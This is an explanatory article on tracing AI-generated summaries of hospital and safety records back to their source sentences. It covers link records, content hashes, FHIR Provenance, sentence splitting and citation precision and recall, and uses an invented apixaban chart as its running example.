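# Tracing AI-generated summaries back to source records in medicine and safety reporting

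## What does it mean to trace an AI summary back to its source?

Hospitals, drug-safety offices and accident investigators keep far more written records than anyone has time to read. Some now use large language models (LLMs), the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to summarize them. Tracing a summary means finding the document, and ideally the exact sentence, that supports a given statement in it. Usually, the statement has a short label identifying the source file and sentence, so a reader who doubts it can check the original.

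### Why records need summaries

Medicine has the best figures on how long records have become. *Call me Dr Ishmael* (Patterson, Hekman and colleagues, 2024), a University of Wisconsin study, counted the notes already on file when patients arrived at the emergency department. In 2006, when the electronic record was new, the median visit came with 5 earlier notes and 1,735 words. By 2022 it came with 359 notes and 58,662 words, and in nearly one visit in five the notes were longer than *Moby Dick*. At 250 words a minute, the median chart would take almost four hours to read. An emergency physician, who often takes on three or more new patients an hour, has a few minutes for it at most.

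Much of this text is repetition, because clinicians copy earlier notes forward and templates fill in standard phrases. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, used software to strip copied and templated passages from the 435,797 notes of 1,000 Stanford patients, which removed 47.3% of the text. Repetition wastes reading time and, as *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* points out, obscures where a passage first came from, which someone tracing a statement needs to know.

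Clinicians already use summarising tools routinely. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) lists Stanford's ChatEHR, Penn Medicine's Chart Hero and a feature built into Epic's record software. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians opened about 23,000 sessions in the first three months after ChatEHR's general launch in September 2025, and that they asked for summaries most often. The same team estimated that summaries contained an average of 2.33 statements that the record did not support, although half the summaries had one or none. During the pilot, the errors mostly concerned the order of events, numbers such as laboratory values, who had done what, and the purpose of a patient's care plan. Stanford's training video tells users to verify the output before basing a decision on it.

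Some of these errors can injure a patient. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians tried Epic's tool in 2024. One of them noticed that a summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, as "moderate", when the cardiology note had described it as "severe". A physician who believed the summary could have chosen the wrong treatment. The tool used a March 2023 version of GPT-4, which is far behind current models, but the same error would be just as dangerous if a newer model made it.

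Mistakes with blood thinners can be especially dangerous. The drugs slow clotting, so a patient who wrongly goes without them may form a clot, and a patient who takes them during a bleed may keep bleeding. A summary that misreports whether a patient is on a blood thinner could lead a doctor into either mistake. Coroners have described both dangers in ordinary care, with no AI involved. AusDoc's *Hospital failed to restart patient's warfarin* reports that a 76-year-old man died of a clot in the lung three days after discharge from an Australian hospital, which had stopped his warfarin and left his family doctor to restart it. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Ruth Eggleton* report, a British coroner found that staying on the blood thinner rivaroxaban during a bleed inside the skull had contributed to a woman's death. Another coroner warned in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Clive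 Hyman Prevention of future deaths report* (2026) that people who take apixaban, a similar drug, may feel well after a blow to the head and go on taking it while they bleed.

### An invented example

The records below are invented. A patient who takes apixaban goes into hospital for an endoscopy, an examination of the gut with a camera on a flexible tube. Two notes in the chart concern the drug.

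- Discharge note DN-07, sentence 12: "Apixaban held on 2 March for endoscopy."
- Discharge note DN-07, sentence 13: "Restart apixaban 5 mg twice daily on 6 March if no bleeding."
- Clinic note CN-09, sentence 4: "Black stools since 8 March; apixaban stopped by GP on 9 March."

"Held" means paused, and a GP is a family doctor. Black stools can be a sign of bleeding in the stomach or upper gut. From this chart an LLM produces a summary that contains the following sentence:

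> "Apixaban was restarted after endoscopy [DN-07:s13]."

The part in brackets is a **link**, which points from a summary statement to one or more source sentences. DN-07 identifies the file and s13 identifies the sentence. Research papers also use the words "citation" and "attribution" for such a link. The example is enough to define these terms, but it has faults, which are discussed later.

### The terms

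A **source record** is the original document or data entry that a summary is meant to report. This wording is close to the definition in ICH E6(R3), the international guideline for clinical trials. ACRP, a professional body for clinical researchers, reproduces that definition, which covers original documents or data and certified copies of them in any medium, from a patient's chart to wearable sensor readings. In other fields, the source record may be a report of a suspected drug reaction or a pilot's account of a near miss. DN-07 is a discharge note, so it is itself a kind of summary of a hospital stay, but once it is in the chart, it is a source record for anything that a person or a model later writes from it.

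An **extractive summary** copies sentences from the source, while an **abstractive summary** states their content in new words. An extractive summary of the invented chart might reprint sentence 13, and a program could confirm the copy by checking for an exact match. "Apixaban was restarted after endoscopy" is abstractive. That wording appears in neither note, so someone has to judge whether it means the same thing as the original. Most LLM summaries are abstractive, so a text search isn't enough to check them.

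Some systems combine paraphrase with exact quotation. *MAPLE* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) is a test collection built from abstracts of melanoma trials. Each summary may be paraphrased, but the evidence attached to it must be a passage copied word for word from the source. The software can then highlight that passage in the source, so the reader can check the summary without having to trust a second paraphrase.

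A **claim** is the smallest part of a summary sentence that can be true or false by itself. The apixaban sentence contains at least two claims, that the patient went back on the drug and that this happened after the endoscopy. Either could be right while the other was wrong, and a single verdict on the whole sentence wouldn't show which. For this reason, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, instruct an LLM to split its summary into the smallest possible claims and then match each one to a passage of the source.

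A claim has **support** when the linked source sentences, read in context, are enough to establish it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for this. A statement *s* linked to a passage *P* passes if an ordinary reader would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". In the invented chart, "According to DN-07, sentence 12, apixaban was held for an endoscopy" passes.

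The test allows for some reasoning. One passage in the paper gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release of his first solo album in November 1968. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out passes, although the reader has to work out his age from the two dates. The reader may also need context to understand the statement itself. "He was 25 years old" can't be judged until the reader knows who "he" is and which moment the sentence refers to. Clinical notes often need this kind of completion. For example, "6 March" in sentence 13 has no year, so the reader must take it from the date of the note.

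Shah and colleagues count two kinds of unsupported claims separately. A hallucination is a claim that nothing in the source text supports, such as a procedure that nobody documented, and an inaccuracy is a claim that the source contradicts, such as a laboratory value of 5.0 where the record has 3.5. The average Stanford summary had 2.33 unsupported claims, of which 0.73 were hallucinations and 1.60 were inaccuracies. So for most of these claims, a reader who checked the record could have found a sentence that contradicted the summary.

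Support is a relation between two texts, and Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether the source is true. That matters because source records can be poor. In what appears to be the same Australian warfarin case, a doctor who had not been involved in the patient's care wrote the discharge summary six weeks after the patient left hospital, by which time the patient was long dead. According to the limbic's *Hospital's warfarin decision blamed for gastroenterology patient's death*, the summary contained conflicting advice about restarting the drug. An AI summary could report such a document exactly, and link every claim to the passage that supports it, but still repeat the conflicting advice.

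**Coverage** is the degree to which the summary includes what matters in the source records, so checking it starts from the records, whereas checking support starts from the summary. Lin and colleagues break coverage into two judgements about each source sentence: whether a clinician would want its content in the summary, and whether the content is there. If a clinician would want the content but the summary lacks it, that is an omission.

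Their data show roughly how much any summary has to leave out. They took the notes from 5,000 hospital stays (2.9 million sentences, or about 580 per stay) and had an LLM compare each sentence with the account of the stay written by the patient's own doctors. Only 5.9% of the sentences were directly stated in that account, and 63.5% had no bearing on it. The difficulty is choosing what to leave out. In the written comments that Kahl and colleagues had on 147 summaries, physicians complained of missing information 46 times and of hallucinations 5 times. Links offer little help with missing information, because each link starts from a statement in the summary.

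**Provenance** is the recorded history of a piece of text. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, defines it in *PROV-DM* (2013) as a record of the people, institutions, entities and activities involved in producing a thing. For the apixaban sentence, that record would show which notes the software loaded, which model and instructions it ran, when, and on whose behalf. A link shows the reader where to look but doesn't record how the sentence was produced.

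The standard also cautions that an input may not influence the output. A painter may mix a colour and never put it on the canvas, in which case the finished painting does not derive from that paint. Similarly, a model may receive a note that has no effect on a particular sentence of its output. Researchers use the term "provenance" loosely. Kambhamettu and colleagues, for instance, call their pointers "provenance links", while noting that these need not reflect how the model arrived at the summary. Their system writes the summary first and looks for matching passages afterwards.

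### What the reviewer does with a link

To check the statement "Apixaban was restarted after endoscopy [DN-07:s13]", a reviewer opens file DN-07, compares sentence 13 with the statement, and then accepts or corrects the statement.

Software can take over the first two steps. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes a screen on which every sentence of the summary is clickable. A click opens the note beside the summary, scrolls to the matching sentence and highlights it, and the reader then goes back to where they were. The interface in *Traceable Text* keeps both texts on screen from the start and highlights the source passage when the pointer rests on a claim. Pointing at a source passage also highlights the claim that reports it.

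The reviewer has to make the comparison, taking the claims one at a time and checking whether the source sentence has the same drug or diagnosis, the same event and the same point in time, and whether its wording is equally strong. In the aortic valve case, the reviewer would only have had to compare "severe" on one side of the screen with "moderate" on the other. If the two texts disagree, the reviewer rewrites or deletes the statement. If the statement is right but the link leads to the wrong place, the link needs fixing.

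Checking every statement against its source is slow. Kambhamettu and colleagues asked physicians trained in clinical informatics to validate entire summaries, including their links, and propose corrections. A typical summary had 150 words and its source 300, and each pair took 10 to 25 minutes, several times as long as reading both texts in full. Clinicians are unlikely to do that at work. The 46 medical students, residents and attending physicians who tried the click-to-inspect screen wanted to check only what was clinically important or surprising.

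Links should make this selective checking quicker, because a reader can look up one sentence instead of rereading the record. The time saved depends on how short a passage the link points to. Chu and colleagues call a claim *traceable* if it names its source, and *locatable* if it also directs the reader to the few relevant words. The melanoma abstracts in their collection average 13.6 sentences, and a summary of one aspect of a trial relies on 1.44 of them on average. The difference is far greater in a hospital chart, where sentence 13 of DN-07 has twelve words and the median emergency patient's notes have 58,662.

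One participant said the click-to-inspect screen "saves a lot of time," but this is only an impression. Parambath and colleagues, who all hold shares in the company that built the screen, used made-up charts and did not measure how long checking took or how many errors it caught. A reviewer also saves the most time by reading only the highlighted sentence, and less if they go on to read the sentences around it or the next note in the chart.

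## How are files and sentences identified, and what keeps an identifier pointing at the right text?

A reviewer who clicks on [DN-07:s13] needs to see the same sentence that the model received. But the number 13 comes from a particular program counting the sentences in a particular version of the note. If anyone edits the note, or a different program counts the sentences, the thirteenth sentence may be a different one.

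### From file to identifier

Software can get from a file to a working identifier in six steps:

1. It saves the original file and gives it an identifier, such as DN-07.
2. It converts the file to plain text, dropping fonts, page layout and markup.
3. It splits the text into sentences.
4. It numbers the sentences and notes where each one starts and ends.
5. It stores the text and the numbering as version 1. A later edit becomes version 2, and version 1 stays as it was.
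6. When someone clicks on a link, it finds the file, the version and the sentence, and shows them. Programmers call this "resolving" the identifier.

Anthropic's *Citations* describes a commercial feature for developers who use the company's Claude models. The feature splits plain text and PDFs into sentences and returns each citation with the quoted passage and its position. For plain text, the position is a pair of character numbers, counted from 0. For PDFs, it is a pair of page numbers, counted from 1. In both cases the end number is one past the last character or page quoted, so a quotation from page 5 has the position 5 to 6. A program that mixes up these conventions will open the wrong passage.

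The feature also numbers the documents, but only by their order in the request. "Document 0" could be the discharge note in one request and the clinic note in the next, so the hospital's software has to convert that number to DN-07 before it stores the link.

Two programs can measure different lengths for the same text. The "µ" in "50 µg" is one character but takes up two bytes in UTF-8, the usual encoding, so every later position is one higher in a program that counts bytes than in one that counts characters. The W3C's Web Annotation Data Model, a standard for attaching comments to passages of a document, specifies that software removes markup and then counts positions in characters.

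### The link record

The short label in the summary is for the reader. Behind it, software can store a fuller record. For the invented link, it might look like this:

| Field | Value | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| File identifier | DN-07 | Opening a different document |
| Version | 1 | Opening a later edit of the note |
| Content hash | sha256:4be1…c07a (shortened) | Missing a change to the stored text |
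| Sentence number | 13 | Having to search the whole note |
| Character positions | 852 to 912 | Losing the passage if another program splits the sentences differently |
| Quoted text | "Restart apixaban 5 mg twice daily on 6 March if no bleeding." | Showing the wrong words without noticing |
| Conversion software | converter 2.5 | Losing track of an update that changes the text or the numbering |

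Several of these fields deliberately describe the same passage. The W3C standard allows this so that if one description fails, another may still work. It describes character positions as "very brittle", because any edit can shift them, and recommends also recording the version of the text.

A **content hash** is a short string that a program calculates from every byte of a file. SHA-256, a common method, gives 64 characters whatever the length of the file, and changing one letter produces a very different string. To check a note, software recalculates the hash and compares it with the stored one. A match shows that the bytes have not changed since the first calculation.

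A matching hash does not show that the content is true. The Australian discharge summary with conflicting advice about warfarin would pass this check. A hash also doesn't identify the note's author, and anyone who can replace both the note and the stored hash can hide a change.

If a hospital updates its PDF converter, the original PDF still matches its hash, but the converted text and its sentence numbers may change. Hashing both the PDF and the converted text would detect this.

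### What happens when someone edits the note

Suppose the software stores only "DN-07:s13", and someone later adds "Lives alone." near the top of the discharge note. Every sentence below it moves down by one, so the old sentence 12 becomes sentence 13. The link beside "Apixaban was restarted after endoscopy" now opens "Apixaban held on 2 March for endoscopy." The software reports no error, because the note still has a sentence 13. A reviewer would conclude that the model had cited a sentence about stopping the drug as evidence for restarting it.

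Character positions fail differently. The new sentence and the space after it add 13 characters, so positions 852 to 912 now contain "r endoscopy. Restart apixaban 5 mg twice daily on 6 March if". The reviewer can at least see that something is broken, but the passage cuts off the condition, "no bleeding".

A frozen version prevents both errors. The link record specifies version 1, so the software opens version 1, where sentence 13 is still the instruction to restart the drug. The software can also warn the reviewer that a version 2 exists. A stored quotation works without an archive. The software compares the quotation with the current sentence 13, finds that they differ, and searches the note for the quoted words, which are now in sentence 14. The quotation helps less if the editor changed the sentence itself, for instance from "6 March" to "8 March". The search then finds nothing, and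 only the frozen version can show the reviewer the surrounding text as it was.

Keeping old versions and quotations helps identifiers point to the right text, but it also means keeping more copies of patient data. This conflict is easy to see in the design that Kazemzadeh, Minaifar and colleagues (2026) describe in *EHRSummarizer*. Their software retrieves selected kinds of data from the chart, such as diagnoses, medication orders and allergies. It groups them by topic, keeps their timestamps, removes repeats, and passes the result to the model with instructions to summarise nothing else. *EHRSummarizer* also proposes a status label for each topic, so that a failed search for allergies isn't mistaken for a patient having none.

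This limits where a reviewer has to look, because every supported statement should trace back to something in the package. However, the hospital can set the software to discard the package once the summary is finished. Anyone who checks the summary a month later must then use the live chart, which may have changed. A compromise would be to discard the text but keep the version numbers and hashes, which would work if the chart system keeps old versions. The design is a proposal that has been demonstrated only on synthetic and test data. Links from individual statements to their sources are a possible future addition.

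### Text that is hard to number

Clinical notes are harder to split into sentences than ordinary prose. Kreuzthaler and Schulz (2015), in *Detection of sentence boundaries and abbreviations in clinical narratives*, note that a period can end a sentence or mark an abbreviation, and that clinical notes are full of abbreviations. *Cohort Selection for Clinical Trials From Longitudinal Patient Records* gives the examples "vit. D" and "q. Sunday" (every Sunday). In both, a capital letter follows the period, which many programs treat as the start of a new sentence. A program that splits "vit. D" in two loses the mention of vitamin D and raises the number of every later sentence by one. If the hospital later installs a better splitter, those numbers change back, even though the note itself hasn't changed.

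That paper's method deleted such periods before splitting. This gives better sentences, but each deletion shifts all later text by one character. *ReGround* (2026), which works with peer reviews of scientific papers, uses a method better suited to links. Its splitter marks abbreviations as protected and ignores the periods inside them without changing the text, so character positions still match the original.

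Other notes have too little punctuation. According to *Recurrent Deep Network Models for Clinical NLP Tasks*, common sentence splitters, including the one in the NLTK toolkit, perform poorly when sentences don't end with punctuation. The click-to-inspect system of Parambath and colleagues cuts the text at line breaks, bullets and wide gaps before applying NLTK's splitter. It has no special handling for abbreviations.

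*FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2024) reports how often splitting notes into sentences went wrong in 2,168 notes from three hospital systems. In progress notes, which doctors write daily, 10.4% of the "sentences" were fragments, compared with 3.6% in discharge summaries. In procedure notes, 6.0% were fragments and another 9.0% were stray formatting characters. One fragment was "101 mEq/L", a concentration with no indication of what the laboratory had measured, so a reviewer who followed a working link to it would learn almost nothing.

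An LLM may not divide the notes any better than fixed rules do. *CNSight* (Surana, Law and colleagues, 2025) tested a related task, finding where each section of a hospital note begins. On unstructured notes, the rule-based toolkit MedSpaCy scored 88.3 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false boundaries. GPT-5-mini scored 63.9, mainly because it missed about half of the boundaries. GPT-5-mini was a small model even in 2025, and today's best models may well do better. But fixed rules also number the same text the same way every time, which an LLM may not.

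Some systems send the model blocks of text instead of single sentences. A block that ends at an arbitrary character could separate "Restart apixaban" from "if no bleeding" and turn a conditional instruction into an unconditional one. *A hybrid RAG and rule-based reasoning framework for technical document analysis* describes software that avoids this by ending blocks only where a sentence ends. It aims for blocks of about 1,200 characters and keeps any sentence longer than that whole.

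#### Tables and scanned pages

A number in a table means little without its row and column headings. Parambath and colleagues cut text at wide gaps, which would turn each cell of a table with space-separated columns into its own "sentence". It would be safer to make each row one unit and repeat the column headings in it. Anthropic's feature allows this because developers can supply their own blocks, which it doesn't split. The W3C standard can also point to a single row or cell.

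A scanned page is a picture, so it has no text to number. Anthropic's feature cannot cite scans unless the PDF also contains extractable text. Optical character recognition (OCR) can produce that text, but it makes mistakes. If OCR reads "5 mg" as "6 mg", the stored quotation will contain the same mistake, and comparing the quotation with the OCR text will not reveal it. The reviewer needs to see the scanned image, so a link record can hold a page number and the coordinates of a rectangle on the page, which the W3C standard also supports.

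#### Translations and copied notes

A translation needs its own file identifier and its own sentence numbering. *ParaMed* compared *New England Journal of Medicine* articles with Chinese versions translated sentence for sentence, so the sentence counts should have matched. The median difference between the counts was one sentence with Punkt, the splitter in NLTK, and zero with another program, eserix. One extra sentence near the top misdirects every link below it. A summary based on a translation should therefore store which translated sentence corresponds to which original one, and let the reviewer open both.

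Copied-forward notes cause the opposite problem, because the same sentence exists in many places. If a quotation matches several passages, software following the W3C standard should treat all of them as selected. Storing a few words before and after the quotation usually separates them, but not if a clinician copied the whole paragraph. In that case, only the file identifier and version show which copy the model received. If a doctor copies an entry about a paused drug into a note a week later, the new note's date may also make the pause look more recent than it is. Software could help by listing the other copies, oldest first.

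### Why software should handle the identifiers

An LLM generates identifiers the same way it generates the rest of its text, so it can write "DN-70" instead of "DN-07", and the wrong identifier looks as convincing as the correct one. Software can copy the identifier exactly, or at least check that it exists.

Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes how the company's engineers came to divide the work this way. They wanted to turn the logs of industrial shifts into structured summaries for the next crew. At first they gave an LLM the whole log and asked for the whole summary. Every output had a valid format, but none had all the required sections filled in. The engineers then checked each field of the summary and found that more than half held values already in the log, including times, entry identifiers, severity ratings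 and the operators' own descriptions. They wrote that a model asked to generate these values is just copying them, and sometimes makes mistakes.

In the new version, software copies those fields. The model only makes judgements, such as which section an entry belongs in, and returns each one with the entry's identifier. The software looks up that identifier in the log, builds the record from the original entry, and adds the judgement. If the model also returns a severity rating that differs from the one in the log, the software keeps the original and records the discrepancy. An invented identifier would cause an error in the published code because the lookup would find no such entry.

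The copied fields matched the log in every test, and the share of summaries with all their sections rose from 0% to 47%, then 73%, and finally 100%. The tests used synthetic logs, including 15 in the evaluation that guided the repairs, and a complete summary can still be wrong. The lookup also doesn't detect when the model picks a real but incorrect entry. In a final step, the model links each conclusion to the log entries behind it. Microsoft calls this step the "newest and least validated".

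The same division of work suits clinical links. The model can choose from a list of labelled sentences, and software can check the label and fetch the quotation. In Anthropic's citations feature, the model outputs a citation in a compact standard format, and software converts it into the quoted text and its location. In May 2026 Anthropic described these citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers". A valid pointer leads to a real passage, but that passage may not support the statement. The service also doesn't guarantee that every extracted value has a citation, so Anthropic tells developers who extract data this way to check for missing ones.

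### Recording the history of a summary

A link record covers one statement. To reconstruct how the whole summary came about, a reviewer needs its provenance. PROV, the W3C's model for this, has three basic parts. An **entity** is a thing, such as a note or a summary. An **activity** is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities, and an **agent** is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears some responsibility for it. For the apixaban summary, a short PROV record could read:

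```
entity(ex:DN-07-v1)
entity(ex:summary-31)
activity(ex:run-88)
agent(ex:summary-software)
used(ex:run-88, ex:DN-07-v1, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:summary-31, ex:run-88, -)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:run-88, ex:summary-software, -)
```

In words, the summary software carried out run 88, which used version 1 of the discharge note and produced summary 31. The hyphens stand for omitted details, such as times.

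HL7's *Resource Provenance* adapts PROV to health records. HL7 is the organisation behind FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data between computer systems. FHIR calls each unit of data, such as a laboratory result or a document, a "resource", and Provenance is a resource that describes the history of other resources. The same event might look like this in FHIR, with a human reviewer added:

```
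{
  "resourceType": "Provenance",
  "target": [
    {"reference": "DocumentReference/summary-31/_history/1"}
  ],
  "recorded": "2026-03-10T09:14:20Z",
  "agent": [
    {"type": {"text": "author"},
     "who": {"reference": "Device/summary-software"}},
    {"type": {"text": "verifier"},
     "who": {"reference": "Practitioner/reviewer-5"}}
  ],
  "entity": [
    {"role": "source",
     "what": {"reference": "DocumentReference/DN-07/_history/1"}}
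  ]
}
```

The "target" is the summary, and the "entity" is the note used to produce it. The ending "_history/1" specifies the version. References must include the version wherever a system needs to tell versions apart, and HL7 has kept that rule in the draft of FHIR's next release. A new document often has no version number until the system has saved it, so HL7 advises sending the document and its Provenance record together, as one transaction. Otherwise the system might save the document but fail to save the Provenance record.

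A Provenance record can also include a digital signature, which shows that the content is unchanged and ties it to the signer. Like a hash, a signature can't show that the content is true.

A valid Provenance record may still be of little use to someone tracing a statement. Only the target and one agent are compulsory, so the list of sources can be empty. FHIR doesn't require every system to keep old versions. A reference must identify its document unambiguously, but the document doesn't have to be accessible. The source entry also identifies only a whole document, so finding sentence 13 still depends on the link record. Some specifications built on FHIR are stricter. For example, *Mobile Cross-Enterprise Document Data Element Extraction (mXDE)* requires data that software has extracted from a document to carry a Provenance record identifying that document.

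HL7's draft *AI Transparency on FHIR* requires any resource that AI has produced or altered to carry the label AIAST, short for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". The label doesn't show how much of the content came from AI or whether a person reviewed it. A Provenance record can add those details, and one example in the draft lists the AI system, the human verifier, the clinical data the system received and the prompt. That record is optional, so an AI summary can comply with the draft without any record of the notes it was based on.

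## How does a system choose the source sentences for a statement?

Even when every sentence in a chart has an identifier, the system still has to match each statement to its source, such as "Apixaban was restarted after endoscopy" to sentence 13 of DN-07. It can do this in five main ways. The model can cite numbered sentences as it writes, or write only from sentences the system selected beforehand. Software can compare each finished statement with the record and pick the most similar sentence, or derive the links from weights that the model calculates while writing. The system can also show the reader the source sentences themselves, without rewriting them.

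### Precision and recall

To test a method, researchers usually have people list the source sentences that a summary should cite, then compare that list with the system's citations. **Citation precision** is the share of the system's citations that are on the list, and **citation recall** is the share of the list that the system cited.

Suppose a doctor wants to know what happened with apixaban in the invented chart. An expert would list three sentences: DN-07:s12 (the hospital paused it), DN-07:s13 (the instruction to restart it) and CN-09:s4 (the GP stopped it). The system cites DN-07:s13 and DN-07:s2, which is about the patient's diet. One of its two citations is on the list, so precision is 50%. It found one of the three listed sentences, so recall is 33%. Many papers combine the two into a single score, F1:

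```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
   = 2 × 0.50 × 0.33 / (0.50 + 0.33) = 0.40
```

When precision is low, the reviewer wastes time reading irrelevant sentences. Low recall can do more harm. Here the system missed the only sentence showing that the patient no longer takes the drug.

Papers define terms such as precision slightly differently. *TRACSUM* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts a citation as correct only if it is on the reference list and supports the summary. For the later MAPLE collection of melanoma trials (earlier titled PCoA), Chu and colleagues define precision more generously, accepting any cited sentence that supports at least one claim, even if the annotator didn't choose it. So a score of 75% on one test and 90% on the other doesn't mean that the second system is better.

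### Citing while writing

The simplest method needs only one request to the model:

1. Software puts a number in front of every source sentence.
2. It sends the numbered text to the model, with an instruction to cite the relevant numbers after each statement.
3. The model writes the statements and the numbers together.
4. Software checks that each number exists and turns it into a link.

*SzegedAI at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Nagy, Nyerges and colleagues, 2025) includes a prompt of this kind, written for ArchEHR-QA, a competition in which software answers patients' questions from hospital notes. The prompt tells the model to work out which sentences are essential, to use nothing else, and to cite only sentences that directly support each claim.

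*Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025) describes a competition set up at the US National Library of Medicine. The organizers paired each real question from public health forums with an excerpt from a real, de-identified hospital note. Annotators marked every sentence of the excerpt as essential to the answer, supplementary or not relevant. The 100 test excerpts averaged 26 sentences, of which 6.6 were essential. The "strict" score counts only essential sentences as correct citations, and the "lenient" score also accepts supplementary ones.

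The organisers' baseline gave Llama 3.3 70B the numbered sentences and had it cite them as it wrote. If a citation was invalid, the organisers returned the output to the model with feedback, up to five times. Against the final answer key, its strict precision was 65.3%, meaning that about two thirds of the sentences it cited were essential. Its recall was 32.8%, so it missed about two thirds of the essential sentences. Checking for invalid citations can't fix these omissions, because the check only covers citations the model has made.

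A citation may also support only part of the statement beside it. In one of the competition's example cases, a patient with blocked bile ducts asked whether medication could have cleared the blockage without a procedure. A sample system answer states that the drug Zosyn treated the infection but was not enough to flush out the stones, and cites sentence 3 of the note. That sentence reports that pus was draining from the bile duct and that the patient should stay on Zosyn for at least a week. It doesn't mention flushing out stones, which nobody would expect Zosyn, an antibiotic, to do. The first half of the statement is reasonable, but the citation makes the second half look equally well founded.

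The prompt by Nagy and colleagues has the same fault. It includes a worked example for the model to imitate, which states that a man's aortic aneurysm "was caused by the rupture" of an aneurysm. This reverses cause and effect, because an aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can then rupture. The cited sentence says only that he was transferred for emergency repair of a ruptured aneurysm.

Models cite much better on shorter, tidier texts. Chu and colleagues gave eleven LLMs the MAPLE abstracts, one at a time, and asked for a summary of a single aspect, such as side effects or funding. They compared the results with 1,799 summaries, which covered 152 abstracts and 16 aspects. Citation F1 ranged from 86.2% to 90.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, but Qwen3-14B, a far smaller model, scored only 0.3 points lower. These models are no longer the best available, and the task is easier than summarizing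 a hospital chart because the abstracts are short and the request already names the topic.

Even so, 11% to 17% of the claims had no single cited sentence that established them. Some of these may rest on two sentences together, which this test doesn't allow for. The models did worse when they also had to mark the exact words that supported the summary, with F1 scores from 66.1% to 84.5%. They usually marked too little. The best of them, GLM-5.1, missed about one in five of the phrases the annotator had marked.

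### Selecting first, then writing

A system can also settle the links before the model writes anything. Chu and colleagues built such a system for TracSum, a test based on 500 abstracts of melanoma trials and seven aspects, including the drugs, the length of treatment and the side effects. They call it Track-Then-Sum:

1. A first model, the tracker, looks at one sentence of the abstract and decides whether it is relevant to the requested aspect.
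2. It does this for every sentence in turn.
3. The sentences it accepts become the citations.
4. A second model writes a short summary from those sentences.

They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for both jobs. To test whether the order matters, they also trained one model to write and cite together, and a version that wrote the summary first and looked for its sources afterwards.

| Order of work | Citation recall | Citation precision | Claim recall | Claim precision |
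|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select, then write | 74.6% | 75.0% | 79.8% | 67.2% |
| Write and cite together | 72.6% | 71.2% | 80.1% | 64.1% |
| Write, then find sources | 62.2% | 66.4% | 81.2% | 58.1% |

Claim recall is the share of the reference summary's claims that the system's summary also contains, and claim precision is the share of the system's claims that the reference supports. Writing first gave slightly fuller summaries but clearly worse links. Selecting first and citing while writing differed much less. Without special training, GPT-4o had a citation F1 of 70.3%, compared with 74.8% for the system in the top row.

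Mistral Large drafted all 3,500 reference answers. Annotators with medical or language-technology backgrounds then rated them and revised the 741 with low or conflicting ratings. The rest are Mistral's drafts, approved by the annotators, so the test may favour systems that choose sentences the way Mistral does.

In the top row, the second model could see the whole abstract as well as the selected sentences. When it saw only the selected sentences, claim recall fell to 67.1%. The researchers suggest that the full abstract helps by explaining abbreviations and technical terms. But with the full abstract, the second model can also use a sentence that the tracker rejected, and the summary's citations would then omit the true source of that statement. A developer therefore has to choose between a more complete summary and more reliable citations.

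This method typically fails when the selector misses a sentence, because that sentence can't reach the summary. Suppose the clinic note had said "Black stools since 8 March. Stopped it on 9 March." A tracker that reads one sentence at a time and looks for apixaban might skip both, because neither names the drug. The summary would then report the restart but not the black stools or the stop. Its links would all be correct, so a reviewer who checked them wouldn't find the omission.

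In the 2025 ArchEHR-QA competition, 20 of the 24 teams that described their systems selected sentences first. One of them, LAMAR, used one LLM to generate practice examples and showed them to another, which picked the sentences. LAMAR had the best strict F1 against the final answer key, 58.8%. It cited sentences more freely than the baseline and found 72.0% of the essential ones, but only 49.6% of its citations were essential.

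Nagy and colleagues compared selecting source sentences before writing with citing them while writing. On the 20 development cases, their best selection system scored 67.2%, against 58.7% for a model that cited while writing. On the 100 test cases, the two scored almost the same (47.2% and 47.0%), though the selection system's answers were still somewhat closer to the reference text. The selector had learned from the same 20 development cases, and the researchers suspect that this was too little data to generalise from. Selecting first probably gives only a modest improvement when there is enough training data.

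These scores also depend heavily on what annotators consider essential. Soni and colleagues scored the same systems twice, first with a preliminary answer key and later with one in which the annotators had settled their disagreements. The strict F1 of a team called ArgHiTZ fell from 60.5%, the highest on the first key, to 50.1%, while the baseline's rose from 33.6% to 43.7%.

### Matching finished sentences by similarity

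Some systems let the model write freely and add the links afterwards. The software turns every sentence, in the summary and in the record, into an **embedding**, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Sentences about similar things get similar lists. To compare two of them, the software calculates their cosine similarity:

```
cos(a, b) = (a1×b1 + a2×b2 + … + an×bn) / (|a| × |b|)

where |a| = √(a1² + a2² + … + an²), and likewise for |b|
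```

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. The software calculates this for each candidate sentence and links the statement to the one with the highest score.

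#### The click-to-inspect study

The click-to-inspect screen of Parambath and colleagues works this way, using all-mpnet-base-v2, a general-purpose embedding model with no special medical training. The summariser records which note each summary sentence came from, so the software compares the sentence only with those in that note. If the best match scores 0.70 or more, the software classes the summary sentence as "verified". Otherwise it is "unverified", but the reader can still click on it. The team chose 0.70 because it seemed to separate good matches from weak ones when clinicians looked at them, but did not validate it statistically.

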